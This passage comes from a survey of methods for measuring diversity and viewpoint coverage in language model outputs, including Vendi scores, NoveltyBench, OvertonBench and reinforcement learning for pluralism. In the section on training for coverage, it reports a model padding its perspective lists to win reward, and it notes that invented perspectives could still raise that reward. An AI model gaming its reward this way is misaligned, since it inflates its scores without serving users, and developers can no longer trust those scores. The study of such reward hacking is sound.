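Suppose two of three responses have a similarity of 0.8 and the third has nothing in common with either. The eigenvalues are (1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.60, 1/3 = 0.33 and (1 − 0.8)/3 = 0.07. Their entropy is 0.85 nats, so the Vendi score is 2.35. If the first two responses were identical, the score would be 1.89, which is also the ordinary effective number for a split of two to one. Three completely different responses would score 3.

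The mean pairwise distance changes little once a sample is fairly diverse. With many responses split evenly among completely different types, it is about 0.5 for two types, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. The Vendi score for the same samples is 2, 4 and 8.

The Vendi score also depends on whether features of the responses vary independently. Suppose each reply recommends either reporting the colleague or talking to her first, and gives either honesty or compassion as the reason. Two replies have a similarity of 1 if they share both features, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. One model always pairs reporting with honesty and talking with compassion. Another uses all four combinations equally often. The mean distance is 0.5 for both models, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second. Like the mean distance, the similarity-sensitive effective number for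 labels is the same for both models.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* extends the method to the other Hill numbers. All of these scores have the strengths and weaknesses of the similarities they are computed from. With ordinary embeddings, the Vendi score would probably rank A above B. If the similarity is 1 for replies that express the same value and 0 otherwise, A scores 1 and B scores 5. Similarities assigned by hand can also be inconsistent. If response 2 has a similarity of 0.9 to both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0 to each other, one eigenvalue is negative and the formula fails.

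### A benchmark of 21 measures

Su and colleagues tested 21 measures that use embeddings. They built sequences of five datasets with 10,000 items each. In each sequence, only one of the three components of diversity (variety, balance or disparity) increased from one dataset to the next. Some sequences used artificial data, and others used sentences from Wikipedia, with the article's topic as the category. For each measure, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when the measure puts the datasets in the right order and −1 when it reverses that order.

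| Family | What it uses | Best measure on Wikipedia text | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | distances between pairs of texts | average distance to the nearest other text | 0.82 |
| Geometry | the space that the texts occupy | spread around cluster centres | 0.85 |
| Distribution | entropy and similar quantities | Vendi score | 0.77 |
| Graph | a network linking the texts | graph entropy | 0.88 |

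Mean pairwise distance did well on the artificial data, but its average correlation fell by about half on real text. Su and colleagues advise against using it, although it is the most common choice. When no single component of diversity matters most, they recommend graph entropy as the first choice and the Vendi score as the second. No measure responded to only one component, so readers can't tell from a higher score which of the three components has changed.

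The ranking depended partly on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance detected an uneven split poorly with one model and well with another. With embeddings designed to capture writing style, the measures could not track differences in topic. Embeddings designed to capture topic may similarly fail to track differences in values, which the benchmark doesn't test. The benchmark also uses single sentences, which are much shorter than most advice from a chatbot.

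### Counting useful alternatives

Another approach is to ask whether a second answer adds anything for the user. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as functionally equivalent if someone who has read one would gain little from the other. For example, a story retold with new character names doesn't count as a new story. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs, trained a small classifier on 1,000 and tested it on the other 100, where it agreed with the human label 79% of the time.

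The classifier compares each new answer with one random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none match. The score, distinct-k, is the number of groups among k answers. Under the definition, set A has about one group and set B has five, so set B correctly scores higher. The classifier might not produce these counts, though. If each comparison had an independent 79% chance of being correct, it would put all of set A in one group 39% of the time and split set B into five groups only 9% of the time.

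Two answers can also be functionally different without reflecting different values. For example, "tell your manager" and "tell whoever runs the fund" are useful alternatives, but both can rest on honesty.

The benchmark has 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and 100 written by hand. With ten samples per prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.76 distinct answers, GPT-4o gave 2.88 and Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74. These models are now old. Eight of the researchers also answered the hand-written prompts, and their answers were more varied than most of the models' answers.

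A second score, utility, takes quality into account. It assumes that a user who has read one answer asks for another with probability p = 0.8:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, or 0 if the answer repeats an earlier one. Ten copies of an answer rated 8 have a utility of 1.8, while ten different answers each rated 5 have a utility of 5. Llama 3.2 1B gave more than twice as many distinct answers as GPT-4o but had a lower utility, 2.81 against 3.27.

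### Predictability to a base model

If responses are repetitive, seeing some of them should make the next one easier to predict. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) base a measure on this idea in *I've Seen How This Goes*. They give a base model, which is trained only to predict text, the prompt followed by all the responses. They then add up −log₂ of the probability it assigns to each token of the last response and divide the sum by that response's length in bytes. The average over random orderings of the responses is aₙ, which measures how unpredictable a response remains when the model has the others as context.

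Random characters would have a high aₙ, so the score also includes a coherence term:

D = C × aₙ, where C = 2^(−h)

and h is the average surprise per byte when the base model sees each response without the others. If h is 1 bit and the other responses don't help with prediction, D is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If they reduce the surprise to 0.2 bits, D falls to 0.1. Noise at 8 bits per byte scores only 0.03. Unless earlier responses make later ones harder to predict, D can't exceed about 0.53.

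OLMo-2-7B's average score on 150 everyday requests fell from 0.48 for the base model to 0.33 after instruction training, 0.29 after preference training and 0.28 after a final round of reinforcement learning. The score depends on the model used to compute it. On one artificial test, Qwen2.5-3B gave scrambled text from several templates a higher score than coherent text of several kinds, while the much weaker GPT-2 ranked them correctly.

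After four sentences from set B, a base model would assign a low probability only to the last word of the fifth, so this measure would probably also favour set A.

| Measure | Set A | Set B | Ranked as more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 0.93 | 0.33 | A |
| Compression | little repetition | much repetition | A |
| Mean embedding distance | larger | smaller | A, very probably |
| Vendi score with ordinary embeddings | higher | lower | A, probably |
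| Base-model surprise | higher | lower | A, probably |
| Functionally different answers | about 1 | 5 | B, if the classifier is accurate |
| Vendi score with similarity based on values | 1 | 5 | B |

These sets are deliberately extreme. Khoriaty and colleagues reported a more ordinary test in which crowd workers wrote either five different continuations of a text or five paraphrases of one continuation. On a subset where distinct n-grams separated the two kinds of set no better than chance, sentence embeddings classified 76% to 85% of the sets correctly, depending on the task, and D classified 63% to 79%. Embeddings can therefore detect that differently worded texts have the same content. The test has no equivalent of set B, where the texts share nearly all their words but differ in values.

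Variety in text and in values can also rise together. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had models reason in 15 different languages before answering in English. For Qwen3-8B, the share of functionally distinct answers rose from 29% to 44%, and the entropy of its answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, rose from 40 to 59 out of 100. Both measures also rose for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. But the two results come from different prompts, and the survey entropy would also rise if reasoning in another language made the answers less stable.

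### Counting only the good outputs

A model that often produces nonsense can look diverse on most of these measures. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters when comparing base models with post-trained ones. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs, even if their code differed.

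On a standard embedding measure, preference-trained models were less diverse than base models and models with instruction training alone. When only valid programs counted toward diversity, the preference-trained models were more diverse than both. Their valid programs were more repetitive than those of the instruction-trained models, but they produced so many more of them that the total variety was higher.

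An invented example shows how both results can hold. If 10 of a base model's 32 programs work and all 10 are different, the user has 10 working programs to choose from. If 30 of a preference-trained model's 32 programs work but half of those are duplicates, the user has 15. The preference-trained model gives the user more choice even though more of its programs are duplicates.

One version of the score compares programs in pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote 16 broken programs and 16 identical working ones would therefore score 0.52 out of 1, although it wrote only one distinct working program. Dividing the number of distinct working programs by the total of 32 gives 0.03, which seems more sensible.

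The researchers also tested 100 creative writing prompts, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge both quality and similarity, and preference-trained models again did better once quality was taken into account. A quality threshold is riskier for advice about values. Removing incoherent replies is reasonable, but a judge biased toward honesty would mark down advice based on loyalty and so remove some of the diversity the study is meant to measure.

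### Which climate solutions disappear

Even an accurate diversity score can't show which topics a model has stopped mentioning, so Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, tracked individual topics in answers about climate change. They wrote 64 versions of a question about the best or most promising way to deal with climate change and sampled 50 answers to each version from each of 29 models, or 92,800 answers in total.

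The models included eight open families, each with a base model of around 8 billion parameters, its post-trained version and a larger post-trained model. The other five models were ClimateGPT, which specialises in climate questions, and four fast models from early 2026: Claude Haiku, Llama 4, GPT-5-Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast.

The list of topics used for counting came from the models' answers. GPT-5-mini extracted the key terms from every answer, and it found 94% of the terms in 195 answers that the researchers had annotated by hand. The full set of answers yielded 95,568 different terms. Software clustered a random 12,000 of them by their embeddings, and the researchers corrected and named the clusters by hand. Each remaining term then went to the topic of the most similar terms in that sample. This gave 48 topics, and a manual check found 89% of the assignments correct.

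For each topic, the researchers modelled the probability p that an answer mentions it:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = baseline + post-training effect + family effect + prompt effect

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The post-training effect has one value for small post-trained models and another for large ones, and each applies to all families and prompts. The last two terms let the odds of a topic vary by family and by wording. Combining the shared effects with these varying terms makes this a mixed model, which keeps the influence of one unusual family or wording from being mistaken for a general effect of post-training.

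Post-training made renewable energy and energy efficiency much more common, and made alternative economic systems, social and political approaches, and nuclear energy less common. For renewable energy, the log-odds were 3.8 higher in large post-trained models than in small base models, which multiplies the odds by e^3.8, or about 45. This difference combines the effects of size and post-training. Peter and colleagues describe the topic as almost 50 times more likely to appear, but the change in probability is smaller. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to 83%.

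The researchers also computed an overall score, the mean pairwise distance between the key terms. Base models scored highest, and post-trained models scored lower, especially large ones. Su and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this measure, but the topic counts don't depend on it.

Asking the four fast models to brainstorm first raised their overall diversity score, but its effects on individual topics were mixed. Renewable energy became less dominant, but clean transportation became rarer. A few mentions of alternative economic systems returned, though most prompts still produced almost none. ClimateGPT had the highest overall score of the alternatives to a base model and stayed closest to the base models' mix of topics, though it too neglected some topics. The fast models mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more than the older post-trained models did, so the narrowing differed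 between models.

The same issue arises with values. Suppose one model drops loyalty and self-protection from its advice, another drops honesty and compassion, and the effective number of values falls from 4 to 2 for both. Users might object strongly to the second change but not mind the first. A researcher could fit the same kind of mixed model to value labels and report the change for each value.

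A second test, on poverty and homelessness, used 51,200 answers from the eight base models and the eight large post-trained ones. The average distance between terms fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Universal basic income and retraining became more common, while landlord reform and pension reform became less common. The effect for landlord reform was −3.1, which would take a topic from 20% of answers to about 1%. Peter and colleagues interpret the climate results as a preference for technical solutions over political ones. The rise of universal basic income, a major political reform, doesn't fit that pattern well.

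Length may explain part of the change. The post-trained models tended to write shorter answers, which leaves less room for secondary topics, and the example prompt asks for a single sentence. Post-training can also make individual responses broader when there is more space. The base model is only a reference point, and some topics may deserve to become rarer. Peter and colleagues accept this and say the aim should be to keep valuable topics, which leaves open who decides what is valuable.

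### Goals that agents set themselves

Measuring the variety of goals raises similar problems. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It studied an autotelic agent, one that generates its own goals, in a text-based kitchen with 143 possible actions, such as opening the fridge or slicing a potato. A 2023 version of ChatGPT proposed goals, described what the agent had achieved and judged whether it had succeeded. The goals are stated explicitly, so researchers don't have to infer them from advice.

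In 10,000 attempts the agent collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions. Many were similar, so the researchers also grouped goals into types by the stem of their first word ("cut the apple" has the type "cut") and computed Hill numbers over the types. This method is quick but crude, because it counts "grab" and "pick up" as different types although they describe the same act, and it would count "put the knife away" and "put dinner on the table" as the same type.

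Replacing the 11 simple example goals in the prompt with 11 more elaborate ones, such as using the oven for the second time, greatly increased the measured diversity. The multi-step goals ChatGPT proposed all involved preparing some kind of meal. The researchers attribute this to the narrow setting, since there isn't much else to do in a kitchen.

Later work has used similarity instead of word stems. *VendiRL* (2025) applies the Vendi score to the skills that agents learn, so "grab" and "pick up" don't count as different if the similarity function scores them as the same act. The researcher still has to choose that function, and the choice determines whether two ways of making dinner count as almost the same skill or as two different ones.

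## Checking whether responses cover the viewpoints people hold

Ten responses can differ in wording, topic and advice and still leave out a view that half of the user's colleagues hold. To detect this, a researcher has to find out which views people hold on a question and then check whether the responses include them.

### Coverage and validity

Suppose a survey finds four viewpoints on the coffee-fund case among office workers: report the colleague, talk to her first, leave it alone, or put a lock on the tin. A chatbot's response discusses reporting her and talking to her, and adds that the user could secretly film her. Wu and Bodhwani define two measures that apply here:

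coverage = (viewpoints in both the response and the survey) / (viewpoints in the survey)

validity = (viewpoints in both the response and the survey) / (viewpoints in the response)

The response has a coverage of 2/4 = 0.5 and a validity of 2/3 = 0.67. These are the same calculations as recall and precision for a classifier.

A response can get a high coverage score by listing many views, including ones nobody holds. If it listed 40 courses of action, with the four real viewpoints among them, its coverage would be 1 but its validity only 0.1. Validity alone doesn't measure what a response omits, so a response that only recommends talking to her would score 1 despite leaving out three of the four viewpoints.

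Paraphrases can inflate validity. If the chatbot words its recommendation to talk to the colleague in three different ways and the researcher counts each one separately, validity rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

Both measures also depend on how complete the survey is. If 2% of the population holds a viewpoint, there is a 30% chance that nobody in a sample of 60 people holds it. A response that includes the viewpoint would then score lower on validity even though some people do hold it, and a response that omits it would lose no coverage. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of Overton pluralism also admits viewpoints that have suggestive evidence but few supporters, and an opinion survey is a poor way to find those.

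### How OvertonBench works

The most detailed attempt to measure coverage with human participants is OvertonBench, from Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*.

1. Choose questions. The benchmark has 60. Fifteen are political and come from Model Slant, a dataset for studying political bias in chatbots. The other 45 come from PRISM, a collection of questions from people around the world, and include whether piracy is theft and whether soulmates are real.
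2. Collect opinions. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matching the census on age, gender and ethnicity and balancing political parties. Each person wrote a short opinion on three of the questions, which gives about 60 people per question.
3. Rate responses. Each person read eight models' responses to the same questions and rated how well each response represented their own perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). This produced 28,992 ratings.
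4. Vote. Each person marked at least ten opinions from other participants as agree, disagree or neutral.
5. Cluster. An algorithm adapted from Polis, an online consultation platform, grouped people who had voted in similar ways. Each cluster counts as one viewpoint.
6. Score. A response covers a viewpoint if the people in that cluster give it an average rating of at least 4, "mostly represented". The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage over all the questions.

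Grouping people by their votes removes the need for software to match opinions that mean the same thing. Embeddings do this badly when two sentences differ by a negation.

One question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The clustering found six viewpoints. The response from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, the view that stricter laws would reduce violence (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%), so its coverage was 2/6 = 0.33. The responses from the other seven models covered none.

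A weighted version of the score weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it, which gives o4-mini about 0.66 on gun control. The weighted and unweighted scores can differ far more. On climate policy, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each covered one viewpoint out of four, so both had an unweighted score of 0.25. But about 80% of participants held the viewpoint o4-mini covered and about 5% held the one Llama covered, so their weighted scores were 0.80 and 0.05.

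The table gives the overall results, with the models' scores adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

| Reference point | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Covering one viewpoint per question (the largest, for the weighted score) | 0.169 | 0.524 |
| Lowest model, Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Highest model, DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| Covered by at least one of the eight | 0.687 | 0.768 |

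A user who read all eight responses would still miss almost a third of the viewpoints. Every model beat the baseline of one viewpoint per question on the unweighted score, but seven of the eight models did worse on the weighted score than a hypothetical model that covered only the most common viewpoint for each question.

The differences between models are small and depend on the questions. Of the eight unweighted scores, only Gemma's differed significantly from the average. On the political questions, o4-mini ranked first and DeepSeek V3 last, while on the PRISM questions, DeepSeek V3 ranked first and o4-mini second to last. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 people and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported o4-mini as the best model overall. It would be more accurate to call it the best on those questions.

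### What the scores assume

People from many countries wrote the PRISM questions, but everyone who rated the responses lived in the United States. A response about whether children should look after their parents in old age could cover the range of American opinion but miss views that are common elsewhere. A language model also generated some of the opinions that early participants voted on, because the researchers needed starting material for the PRISM questions.

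The ratings measure whether people feel represented, which can differ from whether the text includes their viewpoint. Someone who puts loyalty first might give a low rating to a response that explains the case for loyalty and then rejects it. Length and hedging may also affect the ratings, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues plan to study both.

It's also unclear how close to 1 a response could get. The clustering found 17 viewpoints on defunding the police, and a response that gave each of them a sentence might leave few people feeling "mostly represented". o4-mini covered 12 of the 17, so high coverage is possible on some questions. But the study has no human-written responses to show how well a careful person could do. A measure for book reviews by Majer and colleagues is better in this respect because it includes a human comparison. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes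 it as comparing a model's reviews with an equal number of human reviews that weren't used to build the list of perspectives.

The number of viewpoints is another weak point. It ranged from 3 on trans rights to 19 on firing government workers, but Americans probably don't have six times as many views on the second subject. Some clusters also contain very few people. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 2 of 13 viewpoints and o4-mini covered 5. The three extra viewpoints raised the unweighted score from 0.15 to 0.38, although only about three people held them.

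Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked the clusters by comparing votes. People approved of 85% of the opinions from their own cluster and 49% of those from other clusters. But the algorithm used the same votes to form the clusters, so some gap was bound to appear. A test on votes that the algorithm had not used would be more convincing.

Large clusters may also be harder to cover for purely statistical reasons. Suppose that in every cluster, each person has a 25% chance of rating a response 5, a 35% chance of rating it 4, and a 20% chance each of rating it 3 or 2, so the expected average is 3.65. A cluster of one person then counts as covered 60% of the time, while a cluster of 30 people reaches the required average of 4 only about 4% of the time. The small cluster does better because its average varies more, although its members are no happier with the response.

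This could help explain why so many models fell below the weighted baseline. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within majority clusters may be noisier, since people who share a viewpoint don't always agree about whether a response represents it. Under their formal definition, a response covers a viewpoint if a majority of the people who hold it feel represented. In the example, 60% of the large cluster would probably say they do, so the response would meet the definition but fail the calculation.

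The researchers tested lower thresholds, from 3.6 to 3.9, and the top three models stayed the same. The full ranking was less stable. Its typical correlation with the original unweighted ranking was 0.64, which means about 5 of the 28 pairs of models switched order.

OvertonBench also doesn't measure validity. Including viewpoints that nobody in the sample holds doesn't lower a response's score unless the extra material makes people feel less well represented.

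### Coverage and political neutrality

Models rated as more politically neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints. The neutrality ratings come from Model Slant, in which people compared pairs of responses and judged their political slant. Across the 15 questions and seven models in both datasets, the correlation between neutrality and the OvertonScore was −0.41.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this is because a bland centrist answer may seem neutral while representing hardly anyone, and an answer that explains several strong positions may seem biased by comparison. That is plausible, but a correlation across only seven models is very weak evidence. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relationship could be positive. The definitions of neutrality and coverage are a better reason to treat them as different properties than this correlation is.

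### Replacing the participants with a language model

Repeating the study for every new model would be slow and expensive, so the researchers tested whether an LLM judge could predict the ratings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and that person's ratings of other models' responses to the same question, then had it predict the rating for the remaining response. On the political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the person's other seven ratings gave an error of 0.70, so most of the judge's accuracy may come from how generously each person tends to rate.

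The main result is a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's OvertonScores and the human ones. The researchers calculated it by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time with the judge's, recalculating the ranking, and averaging the correlations. Seven of the eight models kept their human ratings in each run, so most of the ranking stayed the same.

The judge's overall scores for each model, which the paper also reports, agree much less well with the human scores. The judge's ranking of all eight models has a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68. The judge's top four included three of the human top four, so the judge could be useful for discarding weak candidates early, the main use Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose.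 It isn't accurate enough to rank models with similar scores.

The judge also needs ratings from real people on each question, so it can extend the benchmark to new models but not to new questions. The researchers used it to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, the lowest of all eleven models. In June 2026, Poole-Dayan and colleagues' website for the benchmark still gave the number of models assessed as eight. All eight date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind current systems.

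### Viewpoints from online discussions

Online discussions contain more opinions than survey responses do, and people volunteer these opinions rather than answering set questions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PLURALEVAL, a method that splits comments from such discussions into claims that each express a single opinion, then checks how many of those claims a model's output contains.

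The accompanying dataset has about 1,200 threads from three Reddit forums. Two are about politics and economics, and in the third people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Software sorts claims that express the same opinion into groups and summarizes each group. A language model then checks whether a response implies each summary. Researchers can therefore measure both coverage and validity without recruiting raters for each new model.

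The main finding is that coverage falls when the user reveals a belief, because models leave out opposing viewpoints. In VAL-Bench, models similarly argued for whichever side the prompt assumed, but here the user only has to mention an opinion. A user who asks what people think about rent control would get a wider range of views than one who first says rent control is a disaster. A coverage score from neutral prompts may therefore overstate the range of views that users see when they share their opinions.

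Peer reviewers of the paper questioned the step that matches responses to opinions. In reply, Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with them 80% of the time, and in most of its errors it accepted opinions that were on the same topic but subtly different. If half of the 100 decisions were acceptances and all 20 errors were of this kind, 40% of the accepted matches were wrong. A reported coverage of 0.5 could then correspond to a true coverage of 0.3.

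Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models remain sound because the judge is lenient toward all of them, but that holds only if it is equally lenient toward each. A long response touches on more topics than a short one, so a lenient judge has more chances to credit it with opinions it doesn't contain.

A reviewer also pointed out that the experiment on users' beliefs counted a viewpoint as covered if any of several sampled responses contained it, although a real user usually sees only one. Another reviewer asked for evidence that people perceive higher-scoring models as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that people would need to know all the viewpoints in a discussion to judge this. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking each person only about their own viewpoint.

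### Models that count too many viewpoints

Any automatic measure of coverage or validity needs a way to tell whether two passages express the same viewpoint. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this. They took 762 arguments for and against 100 claims from Kialo, a debate website, and had GPT-4o rewrite each argument five times in the style of Reddit comments. They then combined several rewritten arguments into one paragraph and asked models to count the distinct opinions in it.

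| Who counted | Exactly right | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44.0% | 1.01 |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 1.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 3.17 |

Models tended to count too many opinions. In one paragraph, eight passages expressed four opinions, and four of those passages made the same point about schools, conformity and mental health. Models typically counted many more than four, probably because they treated differences in wording as differences in opinion. Nie and colleagues examined the 47 paragraphs that all 12 models got wrong and found that 71.5% of the answers were too high and 24.6% too low. These were the hardest paragraphs, so the proportions may differ for the others.

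People were right less than half the time, and two of the models had a slightly smaller average error than people did. Some of the error probably comes from the answer key, which counts every argument on Kialo as a separate opinion. For example, it lists "trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" and "trophy hunting benefits local communities" separately, though a single comment could easily make both points. As with value lists, the count depends on how finely someone decides to divide opinions.

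Overcounting always inflates within-response range, but it can move validity in either direction. Suppose a response has four viewpoints and people support two of them, for a validity of 0.5. If a judge splits a supported viewpoint into three, validity rises to 4/6 = 0.67. If it splits an unsupported viewpoint into three instead, validity falls to 2/6 = 0.33.

Nie and colleagues also asked models which side a mixed paragraph favoured. People were right 85.6% of the time, and the best model, GPT-4o, was right 76.4% of the time. Many of the hardest paragraphs contained arguments that began by conceding a point to the other side, such as the health risks of cannabis, before arguing for legalisation. Models often mistook the concession for the conclusion. Chatbots often use this structure in balanced answers, so a model judging them could easily count a response as supporting a viewpoint that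 it goes on to reject.

### When variety moves into a single response

Post-trained models usually give more similar answers than base models when asked the same question repeatedly. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested whether the variety was lost or instead appeared within single responses. They compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 (base) and Llama 2 Chat (post-trained) on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five responses to each.

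On the controversial questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between two responses to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model. The chat model's responses were also about eleven times as long. GPT-4 sorted each response into "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers to the same question often differed. The chat model presented both sides much more often and was much more consistent from one response to the next.

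Post-training had made models less like the imaginary dice-roller from earlier and more like the essayist. This change affects each measure differently. In the invented example below, people hold two viewpoints on a question. A base model answers yes three times and no twice, and a chat model presents both sides all five times.

| Measure | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of stances across samples | 1.96 | 1 |
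| Viewpoints per response | 1 | 2 |
| Average coverage of one response | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coverage of all five responses together | 1 | 1 |

The base model looks almost twice as diverse as the chat model by the effective number, but half as diverse by the coverage of one response. Pooled coverage, which Mundada and colleagues used, shows no difference between them. A model that answered yes every time would have the same effective number as the chat model, although it would never mention the other side. A study that reports only the variation across samples therefore can't distinguish a model that covers every viewpoint in each response from one that always gives a single opinion.

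To test whether post-training had removed anything useful, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how much of the information in each base model response also appeared in the chat model's response. The base responses with the most missing information tended to be unhelpful, so the researchers concluded that little of value had been lost. This conclusion is weakened by the fact that GPT-4 also judged helpfulness. If it rates unusual opinions as unhelpful, losing them will look like an improvement.

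Lake and colleagues' result probably depends on the chat model being allowed to write at length, since the post-trained models in Peter and colleagues' climate study gave shorter answers and dropped topics. Llama 2 is also old and small, and newer models may balance their answers differently.

### Training a model to cover more viewpoints

If coverage can be scored automatically, a developer can train a model to increase it. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, did this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that earn a high reward. They started from the dataset behind *Value Kaleidoscope*, in which a language model wrote the perspectives on each situation and people reviewed them. Each training response contained a list of perspectives and a summary for the user, and the reward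 had three parts:

- up to 1.5 points for coverage, the share of the reference perspectives that match one on the response's list
- up to 0.3 points for uniqueness, the share of the listed perspectives left after merging near-duplicates
- up to 0.2 points for using the right format

The researchers trained an embedding model to match listed perspectives to reference perspectives. In early tests, it often matched several listed perspectives to the same reference because the perspectives reused words from the question. The researchers therefore masked those words, accepted a match only if each perspective was the other's closest counterpart, and allowed each perspective to match only once. For situations with five reference perspectives, a model trained without these rules had an average test-set score of 39.4, compared with 54.6 with them.

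Responses kept growing during training without the uniqueness reward, as the model padded its lists to try to get more matches, whereas their length levelled off when the reward was included. The extra length did not improve coverage, and the share of distinct perspectives fell by 6 to 8 percentage points.

Neither reward measures validity. Suppose a response matches five of ten reference perspectives. Adding five invented perspectives that differ from each other and from the rest of the response would leave its coverage at 0.5 and its uniqueness at 1, so the reward would not change. If one of the five matched a reference, the reward could go up. Penalising repetition therefore discourages padding a response with paraphrases but not with invented perspectives. A reward for validity would address this, provided the reference list was complete enough that the reward did not penalise real minority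 views.

The table compares a trained model with three others that received an explicit request for several perspectives. The trained model received no such request.

| Model | Match with reference perspectives | Quality, rated by GPT-5.4 | Adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 4.37 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 4.73 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 4.20 | 0.421 |
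| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 4.58 | 0.441 |

Training improved the model's results on every measure, but the match with reference perspectives rose by 73% while the OvertonBench score rose by only 27%. The trained model also clearly beat GPT-5.4 on the first measure but narrowly lost to it on OvertonBench. These differences would make sense if part of the gain came from learning the style of the reference perspectives, since the test set came from the same source as the training data.

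The trained 8-billion-parameter model's score of 0.428 isn't comparable with DeepSeek V3's 0.417, the highest score in the original OvertonBench study. Fu and colleagues used an adjusted version of the benchmark, and their ratings came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas DeepSeek's came from people. Comparisons within their table are safer because every model had the same judge, though a judge can still favour one style of response. When a model has learned to name each perspective and explain it in turn, the judge can easily identify the perspectives, but human readers might not feel any better represented.

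The same judge can give the same response different coverage scores depending on its instructions. Suppose a response to the coffee-fund question reads: "Some would talk to her first, some would leave it alone, and some would just put a lock on the tin, but theft is theft and you should report it." If the judge has to say whether the response mentions each of the four viewpoints, coverage is 1. If it has to predict whether someone with each viewpoint would feel mostly represented, only people who favour reporting her are likely to count, and coverage is 0.25.

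## Comparing the spread of values with that of people

A response can cover every viewpoint on the coffee fund without showing how common each one is. Distributional pluralism concerns those proportions, so testing for it requires comparing each label's share among people with its share in the model's outputs. Comparing effective numbers is not a valid test, because people and a model can have the same effective number and no value in common.

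### Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Total variation distance is the share of responses that would need a different label to turn one distribution into the other. If p is a label's share among people and m its share among the model's responses,

TV = ½ Σ |p − m|

The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. A small distance can still hide a missing answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, respondents choose among three answers in the proportions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and a model predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0.0). The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the third answer, which one respondent in ten chose.

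Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, a = (p + m)/2:

JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/a) + ½ Σ m ln(m/a)

A label with a share of zero in one distribution adds nothing to that distribution's sum. The result ranges from 0 to ln 2 (about 0.69) nats. Here are three models compared with the same respondents.

| Model's shares | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Third answer |
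|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.040 | missing |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.007 | present |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.025 | present |

The two measures rank the first and third models differently by closeness to people, because Jensen-Shannon divergence penalises a missing answer more heavily. Neither figure shows which answer is missing, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting rare answers separately. Published figures also differ in their units. The maximum divergence is 1 with base-2 logarithms, and some studies report the square root of the divergence, which turns 0.040 into 0.20.

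The shares of people who give each answer are also estimates from a sample. If 32 people and 32 model responses both came from a population split evenly between yes and no, their shares of "yes" would differ by about 10 percentage points on average by chance alone.

### Errors that cancel between groups

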